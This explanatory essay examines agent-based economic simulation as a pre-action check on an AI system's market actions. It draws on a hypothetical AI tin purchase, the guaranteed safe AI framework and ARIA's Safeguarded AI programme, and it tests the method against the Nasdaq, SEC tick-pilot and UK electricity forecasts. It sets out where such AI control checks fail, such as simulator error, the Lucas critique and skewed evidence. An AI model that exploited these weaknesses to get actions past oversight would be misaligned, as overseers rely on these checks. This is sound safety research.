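# Agent-based economic simulation as a check on an AI's economic actions before it takes them

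## What it means to simulate an economic action before taking it

Agent-based economic simulation is a way of studying an economy by modeling its households, firms and traders individually on a computer. Each follows its own decision rules, and prices, jobs and incomes result from their interactions. One proposed use is to check an AI system's actions in the real economy before it takes them, by simulating each proposed action and then approving, changing or blocking it based on the result.

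Suppose an electronics manufacturer hands its purchasing to an AI system. The system forecasts a shortage of tin and buys a tenth of the year's supply within a month. This follows its instructions to keep the factory stocked at low cost. But the purchase also raises the price of tin, which is used in food cans and in the solder that small repair and assembly shops need. Can makers pay more and pass some of the increase on to people who buy canned food. Solder shops with thin margins cut staff. A trader who promised to deliver tin at last month's price must buy it at this month's, and may default on a bank loan. Mines hire, then lay people off when the buying stops. These are side effects, meaning consequences outside the goal the action was chosen to serve, and none would appear in the manufacturer's accounts.

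Testing the purchase on the real market is a poor way to learn about such effects. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator* that experiments on social systems can cost too much, break the law or endanger people's lives and property. Also, if the system buys the tin, nobody can observe the same year without the purchase, whereas a simulation can run the year both with and without it.

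### The simulators

Thomas Schelling's 1971 segregation model is the usual first example of an agent-based model. Agents from two groups sit on a checkerboard and move when too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. The Santa Fe Institute's *Agent-Based Modeling* describes how a slight preference for similar neighbours is enough to produce segregated districts, though no rule in the model requires segregation.

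Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona (2024), in *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models*, precisely define an agent-based model as one with many distinct agents. Each agent *i* has fixed attributes *a<sub>i</sub>*, such as a firm's industry, and variables *x<sub>i,t</sub>* that change with time *t*, such as its cash or its stock of tin. The economy as a whole has variables *y<sub>t</sub>*, such as an interest rate, and constant parameters *θ*. The model is a rule that takes the attributes, the parameters and all the past values of the *x*'s and *y*'s, and gives the probability of each possible set of present values. A simulation runs the model forward one month, adds the result to the past values, and runs it again for the next month.

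Nothing in that loop forces supply to equal demand. Poledna and Kaniovski (2026), in *Economic Forecasting with an Agent-based model*, list some rules that such models commonly share. Under one rule, a firm raises its price by a fixed step when its stock is low and its price is below the market average, and cuts its price when its stock is high and its price is above average. Shortages and gluts can therefore arise and last for a while, which is useful in a check meant to find trouble. The drawback is that the modeller has to choose many rules, and a critic can call any of them arbitrary.

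An economic digital twin is a simulation of a particular real economy or market, built from detailed data on it and updated as new data arrive. The term comes from space engineering. The National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024) extends it to social systems and makes two-way interaction between the virtual and the real system central to the definition. *Design of policy digital twins incorporating multi-level agent based modelling* (Tipuric, Beltran and colleagues, 2026) describes a common distinction in which a digital *model* has no live data connection, a *shadow* takes in data from the real system, and a *twin* also sends something back. A pre-action check would be two-way, because the simulated result would determine what the AI does in the market and the market's response would flow back as data. Tipuric and colleagues note that policymakers looking for a "digital twin"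 may in practice be offered anything from a validated model to a data dashboard. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) puts self-correcting economic twins at the top of a six-level scale and finds only early prototypes at that level.

In a learned-policy testbed, the simulated households and firms, the planner (the decision-maker that chooses a policy for the economy), or both learn what to do by trial and error instead of following rules written by the modeller. They usually do this through reinforcement learning, in which a program repeats a task many times and shifts towards actions that earn a higher score. In The AI Economist, for example, simulated workers and a tax-setting planner learn side by side. Learned agents can find responses that no modeller thought of, but they learn to do whatever raises their simulated score, which may differ from what real households want.

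Economists have older tools for the same questions. A statistical time-series model estimates how tin prices, output and employment have moved together and projects the pattern forward. An equilibrium model calculates what households and firms would choose if each did the best it could, and solves for the prices at which those choices are compatible. An input-output table records how much each industry buys from every other, so an analyst can trace the effects of a tin shortage from solder to circuit boards to cars. Borsos, Carro and colleagues (2026) report in *Agent-Based Modeling at Central Banks* that central banks have found agent-based models an effective complement to their other tools.

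### The check, step by step

The check begins by setting the simulation's starting state to this month's prices, stocks, orders, debts and jobs. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona call this step initialisation. It is laborious because the data come from sources that were not designed to be combined. Accuracy matters because a simulated can maker with a full warehouse will survive a shortage that would close the real firm if its warehouse is empty.

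Next the operator inserts the action in as much detail as the AI has planned it, including how much tin to buy, from which dealers, over how many weeks, and what the system will do if the price jumps halfway through. The operator then does paired runs, each of which is two simulations that share a starting state and random draws and differ only in whether the AI takes the action.

For any outcome *X*, such as jobs in solder shops, the operator then measures the deviation at each horizon *h*, meaning each number of months after the action:

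*D(h)* = 100 × (*X* with action / *X* without action − 1)

*Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure for a simulator that lets a language model try out policies. For an outcome that is already a share, such as an unemployment rate, it uses the difference in percentage points. When the baseline is close to zero, the ratio becomes very large, and a plain difference has to replace it.

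With invented numbers for the tin purchase, the result might look like this.

| Months after purchase | Solder-shop jobs without purchase | Solder-shop jobs with purchase | *D(h)* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 9,990 | −0.1% |
| 6 | 10,100 | 9,797 | −3.0% |
| 24 | 10,200 | 10,098 | −1.0% |

The paired comparison shows that the shops would have employed 102 more people without the purchase. Comparing employment before and after would not reveal this harm, because there are more jobs at month 24 than at month 1. The check has to cover every horizon because the damage is slight in the first month and peaks at month six.

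The last step is to compare *D(h)* with a limit. If the operator allows no small industry to lose more than 2% of its jobs at any horizon, this purchase fails the check. The AI can then propose a less disruptive purchase, perhaps the same tonnage spread over eight months, and the operator runs the check again.

Two choices in this procedure are easy to overlook: which outcomes to record, and whether a limit applies to the average or to bad cases. A limit on job losses in solder shops has no effect unless the simulation records those jobs separately, because 300 lost jobs would not be noticeable in a total for national employment. A purchase might eliminate 0.3% of jobs on average because it does nothing in most runs and sets off a chain of defaults in a few. A limit may therefore be better expressed as a probability, such as no more than a 1% chance of losing more than 5% of jobs.

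### Noise, and what pairing does about it

Every run of an agent-based model contains chance events, such as which dealer a buyer visits first, which firm loses a customer, or who falls ill. Two runs of the same economy will therefore differ even if the AI takes no action in either. Comparing a run with the action to a run without it mixes the action's effect with this noise, which can hide small effects. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem in models of disease, where introducing a vaccine can appear to increase illness.

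Suppose that in the simulator the tin purchase lowers some outcome by 0.3% on average, and that single runs vary with a standard deviation of 1%. To distinguish this effect from zero with some confidence, the operator wants a standard error (the typical error of the estimate) of about 0.1 percentage points. If the operator does *n* runs with the purchase and *n* without, all independent, the variance of the estimated difference is (1² + 1²)/*n*. Setting this equal to 0.1² gives *n* = 200, or 400 runs in all.

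Pairing can reduce the number of runs needed. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance, so variation the two runs share cancels out. If the paired outcomes correlate at 0.95, the variance over *M* pairs is (1 + 1 − 2 × 0.95)/*M*, or 0.1/*M*, and ten pairs are enough, which is 20 runs instead of 400. At a correlation of 0.5, the operator would need 100 pairs.

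A correlation as high as 0.95 requires deliberate design. The usual method is to start both runs from the same random seed, the number that fixes the whole sequence of random draws. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) explains why this often fails. The generator produces a fixed list of numbers, which the program uses in order. Suppose the tin purchase needs one extra draw, to decide which dealer the AI approaches. Every later event then gets the number one place further down the list. A bakery across the country gets a draw meant for someone else and closes, and the closure looks like an effect of the tin purchase. The paper finds that runs with a shared seed lose much of their correlation after the first such difference.

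The remedy is to tie each random draw to the event that uses it. For example, the same random number determines whether firm 812 loses its main customer in month 7 in both runs, whatever happened earlier in either. With this method, Klein and colleagues cut the number of runs their disease models needed for a given standard error more than tenfold in some applications. The same algebra holds for models of firms and households. However, some events occur in only one of the two runs, such as a new firm opening only because tin is cheap, so there is no matching event in the other run to share the random number.

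Ten pairs of runs are enough to estimate an average, but far too few to check a limit on rare disasters. If the purchase sets off defaults in one run out of twenty, all ten pairs will miss them about 60% of the time.

More runs, paired or otherwise, reduce noise but not simulator error, which is the difference between the effect a simulator predicts for an action and the effect the action would really have. Suppose real dealers hoard tin when they notice a large buyer, the simulated dealers never do, and the true loss is 1.5%. A million runs will then produce a very precise estimate of 0.3%. A narrow band around a simulated result measures how well the operator knows the model, but people can easily mistake it for knowledge of the economy.

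### Why a good forecast is not enough

Reducing simulator error takes evidence from outside the simulator, and three activities that sound alike supply very different amounts of it.

Calibration means choosing a model's parameters so that its output matches known data. Some parameters come straight from records. For the rest, Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona describe trying many combinations of values, summarising the output of each (such as average unemployment and the number of firms that fail), measuring how far it is from the real figures, and keeping the closest combinations. A good match is weak evidence that the model is right, because the values were chosen to produce it. A model with many parameters can often match the same history with several combinations of values, and these may predict different effects from a tin purchase.

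Validation means testing the model against evidence that was not used to build or calibrate it. This is usually done with an out-of-sample forecast, which covers a period whose data the model was not fitted to. For example, the modeller calibrates the model on data up to 2019, runs it into 2020 and beyond, and checks whether the results match the actual data.

Forecasting accuracy measures at most part of what a pre-action check needs. Suppose that over the past decade tin prices rose whenever electronics sold well, and solder shops hired in the same months. A model calibrated on that decade may learn to expect hiring whenever tin prices rise. It will forecast well as long as electronics booms keep driving both. But if a purchase raises the price of tin without a boom, the model will predict hiring while real shops lay people off. Its forecasting record would not reveal this flaw, because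 nothing in the record resembles the purchase.

The check needs to be validated by intervention. The modeller predicts the effect of an action, somebody takes the action, and the prediction is compared with an independent estimate of the real effect, such as one from comparing firms the action touched with similar firms it did not. The modeller can use a past action if its results were kept out of the calibration. The real effect is hard to establish because nobody can observe what would have happened without the action. Mi and colleagues write that counterfactual responses "have no observed ground truth", and they judge theirs by comparison with established economic models, which can show only that a result is plausible. A working check would also skew the evidence, because it would block the actions with the worst predicted harm and nobody would find out whether those predictions were right.

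The general form of this difficulty is the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 objection that behaviour measured under one policy may change when the policy changes, because people form expectations about the policy and act on them. Tin dealers who have always sold to whoever asked will behave differently once they know that an AI buys heavily at every sign of a shortage, perhaps by buying tin before the AI does and selling it to the AI at a higher price. Data from before the AI entered the market do not show this behaviour.

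The Lucas critique applies most strongly to time-series models, because they consist of measured past relationships. In an equilibrium model, households and firms work out their best choices again under the new policy. This avoids the problem to the extent that real people optimise that way and want what the model assumes they want. An agent-based model with fixed rules is vulnerable wherever a rule describes a habit that people would drop. A learned-policy testbed can retrain its agents under the new policy, so they do adapt, but to the incentives the designer gave them. All of these models still need to be tested against a real intervention.

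### The proposal in AI safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known statement of the wider idea of checking an AI's plans against a model of the world before they take effect. Its framework, called guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs would affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, showing that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. In the tin example, these correspond to the simulator, the 2% limit and the final comparison. However, a finite batch of simulated runs yields an estimate, and Dalrymple and colleagues would prefer a proof.

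"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from Level 0 (no model) to Level 5 (no model needed, because the specification holds in every possible world). A trained black-box simulator is at Level 1, and causal models that human experts have fully audited are at Level 3. An agent-based model whose rules economists have read line by line might approach Level 3, while a testbed full of learned agents is closer to Level 1. The paper gives the world economy as an example of a system that people may be unable to model accurately enough by hand, and anticipates that machine learning or another automatic method will build the model in such cases.

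Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex for any such model. First, the guarantee can include the model's uncertainty. If the model goes wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a property proved over *n* steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A 1% chance of error per month lowers that bound to 79% after two years. Second, they argue that an AI can carry out dangerous plans reliably only in a world that somebody can model well. This is somewhat persuasive for an AI plotting to seize control, but much less so for the purchasing system, which can wreck a small industry without being able to predict the economy. Third, they reply that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least puts them in writing. This seems right, but it supports using a simulator as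 one source of evidence more than it supports trusting it to decide which actions go ahead.

Dalrymple also directed a similar programme, Safeguarded AI, at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. The original plan, from early 2024, was to try to build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through verified "gatekeepers". According to an interview in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the agency stopped the programme's machine-learning track in November 2025 because Dalrymple now expected ordinary frontier models to gain the needed abilities soon. It later dropped a planned funding call for cyber-physical applications, in which software acts on physical processes, and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, says rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not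 become openly available. The £59 million programme funded one project close to economics, in which a team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

In the revised plan of May 2026, set out in *Safeguarded AI*, the new director, Ammann, judges timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely and moves £18 million into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. The pre-action check still centres on an upper limit on the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. Ammann lists macroeconomic modelling, along with climate and epidemics, as a possible later application, and suggests that the aim for such models may have to shift from proving them correct to showing that they are consistent.

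## Stock and electricity market rules simulated before they changed

Modellers have rarely been able to test an agent-based model against a real intervention. Markets with formal rules offer the best opportunities, because regulators announce changes well ahead and detailed trading records cover the periods before and after. Around 2000, one group of modellers simulated a new rule for the Nasdaq stock market in the United States before it took effect, and another did the same for wholesale electricity in England and Wales. A later American experiment with small-company stocks shows that the effects of a rule change can be hard to measure even with a control group.

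### Nasdaq's move from sixteenths to pennies

Nasdaq in the 1990s relied on market makers, dealers who offer to buy a share at one price and sell it at a higher one. Investors pay the difference, called the spread, and the dealers earn it. An exchange also sets a tick size, the smallest step by which prices can differ. Nasdaq cut its tick from 1/8 to 1/16 of a dollar in 1997 and soon afterwards faced decimalization, a further cut to one cent.

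A smaller tick lets spreads narrow, since a dealer who quotes in sixteenths cannot offer a spread of three cents. It also makes queue-jumping cheaper. Suppose a dealer has posted a bid of $20 for 1,000 shares. A rival who wants to buy first must bid at least one tick more, which costs an extra $62.50 when the tick is a sixteenth and $10 when it is a cent. The Nasdaq modellers called this a parasitic strategy, because traders who use it beat the best quote by one tick and supply little of the market's trading capacity themselves. If enough traders do this, dealers have less reason to post good bids.

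Nasdaq worked with BiosGroup, a consultancy in Santa Fe, on a simulation that BiosGroup ran for nearly three years, according to CIO Insight's *Case Study*. *An Agent-based Model of the Nasdaq Stock Market*, by Outkin, one of the modellers, describes a market in a single stock whose true value moves at random. Investors see this value with some error. Some trade on the gap between their estimate and the price, while others mostly follow trends. Market makers also watch the flow of orders, so they generally know more than the investors do.

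Some simulated traders followed fixed strategies and others learned theirs by trial and error. When a trader went bankrupt, an evolutionary rule determined what kind of strategy its replacement would use. The modellers wanted traders that could learn because tactics no real trader had yet discovered might become profitable once prices moved in pennies.

Nasdaq also supplied its audit trail, a record of the market maker behind each trade. The modellers first adjusted the simulation until its trade sizes, volumes and prices had realistic distributions. They then fitted the behaviour of individual dealers, and simple rules reproduced some of it with a precision of 60–70%. Few modellers can get such data. *Can Agent-Based Models Probe Market Microstructure?* (Platt and Gebbie, 2016) found that models of intraday trading seem to fail to tie many of their parameters robustly to data, even when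 they match orders realistically. The audit trail gave the Nasdaq team far more to fit than a series of prices, but it does not remove that problem.

Outkin's list of publications includes a conference paper on the simulation, *Sixteenths or Pennies?*, from March 2000, about a year before Nasdaq began switching to decimal prices. Nasdaq converted its first 14 stocks on 12 March 2001, a second group on 26 March and the rest on 9 April, according to Mondo Visione's *Nasdaq To Complete Decimalization On Monday* (2001).

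### Six predictions and who marked them

Outkin (2019), in *Nasdaq Modeling and Complex Systems Prediction*, counts five of six predictions as correct. The modellers scored the predictions themselves, relying heavily on a report by Nasdaq's research department. Outside evidence supports a lower score. One prediction held up well, one failed, and the other four are so loosely worded or so hard to measure that almost any outcome could fit them.

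The failed prediction appears to be the one about trading volume, the only prediction with numbers. Outkin does not name it, but volume is the one missing from the earlier list of successes. The modellers expected volume to rise by between 15% and 600%. It rose 1%, and the number of trades rose about 5%, according to the Nasdaq report as summarised in PLANSPONSOR's *NASDAQ Reports Smooth Sailing with Decimal Switch* (2001).

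The modellers' successful prediction was that undercutting, a parasitic strategy, might become more effective. Nasdaq's researchers later reported more stepping ahead of customers' orders, particularly on the electronic networks that had begun to compete with dealers. PLANSPONSOR's *SEC Concerned over Decimalization Impact* (2001) reports that Laura Unger of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, told senators that investors were complaining of specialists undercutting them. Specialists are the dealers of traditional exchanges, so that evidence comes mostly from outside Nasdaq, but the tactic is the same. Outkin also cites the later growth of high-frequency trading, in which computers place and cancel orders within fractions of a second. That is weaker support, because faster computers would have encouraged such trading at any tick size.

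The modellers expected these parasites to damage price discovery, the process by which trading moves a share's price towards what the share is worth. In the simulation they could measure the typical gap between the price and the true value, and when there were many parasites, the gap grew as the tick shrank. Nobody can see the true value in the real market, so Outkin claims "strong, albeit indirect" evidence. Later research gives little support. If a smaller tick harms price discovery, a larger one should help it. *Tick Sizes and Market Quality* (Barardehi, Dixon and colleagues, 2022) studied stocks whose tick the SEC raised from one cent to five in 2016. Their prices became less efficient within the day and showed no significant change in efficiency over longer periods. Earlier studies of the same stocks had variously found improvement, harm and no effect.

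The prediction about investors' wealth is nearly unfalsifiable. Average wealth fell in the simulation by an amount the modellers could not distinguish from zero, so they predicted "ambiguous" effects. They count this as correct because not every type of investor gained. However, *Securities Markets* (2005), a review by Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that trading costs had fallen significantly for both small and institutional investors. Traders were gloomier in a survey covered by PLANSPONSOR's *Decimalization Impacts Trading Strategies*, reporting that it had become harder to find dealers willing to commit money to a trade.

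The modellers predicted that market makers' strategies would shift abruptly, which they called a phase transition. They based this partly on trading records from the 1997 tick cut, which had shown such a shift. More than three-quarters of the traders in the same survey had altered their strategies. GAO also found that firms had adopted new strategies and that some dealers earned less, though it attributed part of the decline to other causes. These findings confirm that behaviour changed but give little evidence of whether it changed abruptly.

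Some of the changes went beyond quoting different prices. Finextra's *Switch to decimals to hit Nasdaq fees* reported that Goldman Sachs was considering charging an explicit fee for trades instead of a margin hidden in the spread. Outkin later wrote that people can invalidate a forecast of this kind by leaving the market, moving to another one, setting up a rival trading venue, or lobbying whoever writes the rules.

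The last prediction was that spreads would cluster more, meaning that a few widths would occur much more often than the rest. Clustering on Nasdaq had already led to accusations of collusion among dealers and an SEC investigation in 1996. In the simulation it arose without any collusion, so clustering alone cannot prove a conspiracy. The modellers support their forecast by citing Nasdaq's finding of significant clustering after the switch, but this doesn't show the increase they predicted, because the clustering could equally be left over from before.

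None of the six predictions concerned the size of the average spread, which fell by 51% across Nasdaq stocks, according to the exchange's figures in Finextra. This was probably the largest effect anyone measured at the time. Someone who relied on the predictions to decide whether to allow the switch would have learned a good deal about its dangers without learning of its main benefit.

Loistl, Schossmann and Veverka (2004), in *Tick size and spreads*, did forecast the spread, using a different simulator, KapSyn. They present their numbers as a forecast, but the paper refers to the completed switch, so it appeared too late to be an advance warning. They simulated four stocks in rising, falling and volatile markets at seven tick sizes. For the move from a sixteenth of a dollar to a cent, their predictions ranged from a 2.8% rise in the spread to a 15.5% fall, but the actual spread halved. The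 same method had agreed well with studies of the 1997 tick-size cut, which had found that the spread fell by roughly 11–19%.

The simulated spreads came closer to reality than the forecast did. In the falling market, cutting the tick size from a sixteenth of a dollar to one cent reduced the spread by 52% for Palm, 91% for Juniper and 92% for Genzyme, and raised it by 22% for Cisco, an average fall of about 53%. But Loistl and colleagues fitted a straight line through the spreads at seven tick sizes, from 50 cents down to one, and took their forecast from that line, which flattened the steep drop near one cent. The simulated average may be close to reality by luck, given how much the four stocks differ. Even so, most of the published error came from this statistical step after the simulation, so an audit of the simulator alone would have missed it.

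### A larger tick, with a control group

Nasdaq switched all its stocks within a month, which left almost nothing to compare them with. The next big change to the tick was a controlled experiment. Some in Congress believed that the one-cent tick left dealers too little profit to support the shares of small companies, and in 2012 Congress passed a law requiring the SEC to study the question. The SEC's tick size pilot, which ran from October 2016 to 2018, raised the tick to five cents for about 1,200 smaller stocks and kept it at one cent for a control group of about 1,200 others. A third of the test stocks had to be quoted in five-cent steps, another third also had to trade in them, and the rest followed both rules plus one that steered orders towards venues with public quotes.

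Collver (2017), working at the SEC, simulated the pilot in *An application of agent-based modeling to market structure policy* to study how it would affect market makers' profits. The published code, *A Zero-Intelligence Agent-Based Model of a Modern Limit Order Market*, is much simpler than the Nasdaq model. "Zero intelligence" means that traders place orders largely at random within set limits, without planning or learning. The default market has one market maker, 38 other traders who post offers and 50 who accept them. The user sets the tick and can add a "penny jumper" who undercuts the best quote, much like the parasites in the Nasdaq model.

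Collver dated the first version 1 July 2017, nine months after the pilot began, so the simulation was not a forecast. Others were already writing up the real data by then, since Rindi and Werner (2017) dated the first draft of *U.S. Tick Size Pilot* 30 May. Any match between Collver's simulated profits and the real ones would show that a simple model can reproduce the pilot's effects, which is easier than predicting them.

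Rindi and Werner found that the larger tick raised quote suppliers' profits by about 40% and the cost of a small investor's trade by almost half. Nearly all the extra profit came from stocks whose spread had been five cents or less, about half of the test group. For these stocks the new tick set a minimum spread, and the quoted spread more than doubled. Quote suppliers gained nothing in stocks whose spread had been ten cents or more. *Subsidizing Liquidity with Wider Ticks* points out that 40% is a modest gain for a fivefold increase in the tick. If dealers keep only a fraction of what investors lose, a wider tick is a wasteful way to subsidise them.

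The pilot also helps to test the Nasdaq predictions. Rindi and Werner found no significant change in trading volume relative to the control group. NYSE's *Tick Constrained Stocks* cites the official assessment of the pilot, which found that volume grew somewhat less in the test stocks than in the controls. Either way, volume responds weakly to the tick, so the 1% rise in 2001 was probably not a fluke. The pilot gives more support to the Nasdaq modellers' prediction about parasites. Barardehi and colleagues found that in stocks with spreads of 15 cents or more, the larger tick *narrowed* the spread by about four cents, which they attribute to less undercutting. For stocks with narrow spreads, the larger tick did harm. The mechanism in the Nasdaq model therefore seems to be real but to dominate only where the spread is many ticks wide, and conclusions drawn from a model of a single stock are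 wrong for stocks of the other kind.

The pilot's control stocks, which were meant to show what would have happened without it, changed too. Their quoted spreads widened by 1.77 cents, or 21%. Rindi and Werner compared them with similar stocks outside the pilot, where spreads barely moved, and concluded that most of the change was a spillover from the pilot. Market makers may have shifted their attention to the test stocks, where they could now earn more, and competed less for trades in the control stocks.

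The usual method subtracts the change in the control stocks from the change in the test stocks, which gives a widening of 1.45 cents. If the whole 1.77-cent widening in the control group was spillover, the pilot widened spreads in the test stocks by 1.45 + 1.77 = 3.22 cents, more than twice the usual estimate. The spillover is also the sort of side effect that a pre-action check is meant to find, since it fell on companies that the policy was meant to leave alone. Collver's code has only one order book, so it can't simulate a market maker leaving one stock for another.

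Even with 2,400 stocks to study, researchers disagreed about the pilot's effect on share prices. Rindi and Werner cite research that found the share prices of test companies fell, whereas SEC staff found no effect in *Does the tick size affect stock prices*. Anyone checking whether a simulator had correctly predicted this effect would first have to settle that dispute.

### Electricity bids in England and Wales

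In the electricity case, unlike Collver's, a forecast with a clear direction appeared almost two years before the reform. From 1990, generators in England and Wales sold power through the Pool, a daily auction. Each generator named a price for each of its power stations, and the Pool took the cheapest stations first, adding more until supply met demand. In this uniform-price auction, every station used received the price of the most expensive one needed.

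Wholesale electricity prices stayed high while fuel got cheaper, and consumer groups suspected that the auction was the cause. The regulator and the government proposed to replace the Pool with direct contracts between buyers and sellers, plus a short-term market in which each seller would receive the price it had bid. They expected prices to fall by about 10%.

This "pay-as-bid" rule would change what generators bid. Suppose a nuclear operator offers power at £1 and the operator of the last coal station needed asks £25. The rule is appealing because it avoids paying the nuclear operator £25, but that operator bids £1 only because it knows it will get £25. Once it receives its own bid, it will try to guess the coal operator's price and ask for slightly less. Whether the average price rises or falls depends on how well the generators guess and how they respond to one another, which is difficult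 to work out on paper for a market with a few large firms.

Bower and Bunn (1999), in *A Model-Based Comparison of Pool and Bilateral Market Mechanisms for Electricity Trading*, simulated electricity trading under pool and bilateral market rules. They gave each generating firm its actual power stations, with estimated fuel costs and breakdown rates for 1998. Each simulated morning, a firm looked at its own results from the previous day, knowing nothing about its rivals. If it had sold less than a target share of its capacity, it cut all its bids by a random percentage. If one station had sold more cheaply than the firm's others, the firm raised that station's bid to the next-highest one. If total profit had not grown, it moved its bids randomly up or down by up to 10%. If it had reached its target share and increased its profit, it repeated its last decision.

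Bower and Bunn simulated 750 trading days under each of four sets of rules and took results from the last 250. Each set combined either daily or hourly bids with either a uniform price or pay-as-bid. Prices were lowest under the existing system, which used daily bids and a uniform price, and highest under the proposed system, which used hourly bids and pay-as-bid. They published the results in 2000 in *Model-Based Comparisons of Pool and Bilateral Markets*.

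They trace the increase to two causes. The first is that the big firms faced less competition under pay-as-bid. Under a uniform price, nuclear and other stations that need to run constantly learned to bid close to zero without being programmed to, as real stations did in the Pool. Under pay-as-bid they had to aim near the market price, and sometimes bid too high and lost the sale. The average nuclear bid rose from £1.65 to £102.78 per megawatt-hour. Independent gas stations' share of output fell from 15.9% to 14.0%, while that of National Power, one of the two largest owners of coal stations, rose from 22.0% to 23.8%. The second cause is hourly bidding, which let firms charge far more at six in the evening, when households will buy power at almost any price, than at six in the morning.

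All four versions used the same demand, costs, starting conditions and random number sequences, so the runs were meant to be paired. They probably did not stay aligned for long, because hourly bidding involves 24 times as many bids and so uses up the random numbers faster. Still, the results differ enough that noise seems unlikely to explain the ranking.

The price levels deserve less trust. With hourly pay-as-bid, firms' average bids in the evening peak ran from about £223 to £359, while the real Pool had averaged about £26 in 1997/98. Electricity costs more on a winter evening than in an average hour, but not regularly ten times more. The levels also depend on how much of their output firms have already promised to sell, because this limits what they gain from a high price. Those figures were commercially secret, so Bower and Bunn assumed 60% for the three largest coal generators, and simulated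 prices rose when they lowered it. They also modelled the short-term market as a sealed daily auction, although they noted that only 1–2% of trade in comparable markets is usually at short notice.

### When the opposite happens

Wholesale prices fell around the time the new arrangements began in March 2001, which appeared to contradict the forecast. The new rules could have caused the fall, but so could other changes, many of which Bower and Bunn had listed in 1999. National Power and PowerGen, the other dominant generator, had each agreed to sell power stations with a capacity of about 4,000 megawatts. New gas-fired power stations were opening, and suppliers had begun to compete for household customers. Bower and Bunn wrote that prices might fall despite the reform and that, in hindsight, "it will be difficult to identify which changes have had a beneficial effect".

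That could sound like an excuse prepared in advance, but the logic is sound. Their forecast compares two sets of rules with everything else held constant. Write *P*(rules, industry) for the price under given trading rules and a given industry structure. The observed change then splits into two parts:

*P*(new, new) − *P*(old, old) = [*P*(new, new) − *P*(old, new)] + [*P*(old, new) − *P*(old, old)]

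The first bracket is the effect of the trading rules once the industry has changed, and the second is the effect of the new structure. Both contain *P*(old, new), the price that the restructured industry would have charged under the old Pool. Nobody observed it, because the Pool had closed. With invented prices, two histories that look identical from outside can support opposite verdicts:

| Price per megawatt-hour | History A | History B |
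|---|---|---|
| Old rules, old industry (observed) | £25 | £25 |
| Old rules, new industry (never observed) | £16 | £22 |
| New rules, new industry (observed) | £19 | £19 |
| Effect of the new rules | +£3 | −£3 |

In both histories the price falls from £25 to £19. Bower and Bunn were right in A, where the new rules raised prices, but wrong in B, so the fall alone cannot refute their forecast. A rise could not have confirmed it either, since a cold winter or expensive gas might have caused it.

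This makes it hard to tell bad forecasts from good ones. One way to still learn from a simulated warning is to find evidence on the missing price. If the firms had sold their stations well before the rules changed, prices in between would have been close to *P*(old, new), except that generators who know a reform is coming may change their behavior before it arrives. A comparable market that kept its old rules would also help, though it could be affected by the kind of spillover that Rindi and Werner found.

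The other remedy is available before the rules change. Bower and Bunn held the industry as it was in 1998, which isolates the effect of the rules but describes a situation that everyone knew would soon end. They suggested using the model to explore restructuring too. If they had also simulated the new rules together with the planned sales of power stations, they would have had a forecast of *P*(new, new) to compare directly with actual prices. A bad match would have exposed a faulty model, although a good one would not prove that the model had the effect of the rules right, because two errors can cancel. Similarly, the operator of an AI system that checks its actions in advance can store a forecast of what will actually happen alongside the estimated effect of the action, and compare the forecast with events even when nobody can observe the effect.

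### Why these markets could be simulated at all

Modellers could attempt these forecasts because exchanges and auctions have written rules. A programmer can code how an auction ranks bids or how an exchange matches orders, then simulate a reform by changing a few lines. In KapSyn, the user sets the tick size before the run starts. The rules also restrict what people can do. Outkin calls this a partial closure of an otherwise open system, since many strategies are possible in a market game but most lose money.

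The models had few types of participant. The Nasdaq model needed only investors and market makers. In Bower and Bunn's simulated Pool, three firms produced about half the electricity, and public records listed nearly every power station in the country. Each of the three models covered a single market, so none had to represent how a higher electricity price affects a steelworks or its workers. Each reform also had a timetable, so the modellers could record a forecast in advance and others knew when to look for the effect.

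An AI system that plans to buy a tenth of the year's tin knows when it will buy, but it has few of the other advantages that make a change in stock or electricity market rules easier to simulate. Can makers, solder shops and mines trade in different markets with no common set of rules, and the harm reaches them through prices, debts and wages that no single exchange records.

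## The Austrian agent-based model and forecasts of whole economies

Checking the tin purchase requires a model of a whole economy, and people will reasonably ask whether the model can forecast that economy before they trust it with anything harder. Until recently, most builders of such models tried only to reproduce general patterns, such as booms and slumps or a few huge firms among many small ones, which many wrong models can also reproduce.

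In *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023) simulated Austria's economy and compared the results with what happened between 2010 and 2019. They were the first to show that an agent-based model could compete with standard forecasting models. Other teams have since adapted the model to Canada, Italy and all 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The model's record is respectable, but a simple formula that contains no firms or households forecasts about as well, which limits what that record can prove.

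### A simulated Austria

The model has one agent for each real person and business. It includes about 4.7 million people who work or look for work, 4.1 million who do neither, and roughly 600,000 firms. A single bank represents the whole banking system. The government collects taxes, pays benefits and buys goods, and a central bank sets the interest rate by a formula based on inflation and growth in the euro area.

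Nearly all the numbers come from Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office. The model uses 62 of the 64 industries in Eurostat's tables, leaving out the two without meaningful output in Austria. For each industry, an input-output table lists the inputs it uses, such as the wood, electricity and transport that go into a euro's worth of furniture. Simulated firms cannot replace one input with another. The accounts show that in 2010 households as a group spent about 94% of their disposable income on consumption, so every simulated household plans to spend 94% of its own. The modellers repeat these calculations for each quarter from which they start a forecast, so each simulation begins with Austria's actual GDP (the total value of what it produces) and the size of every industry in that quarter.

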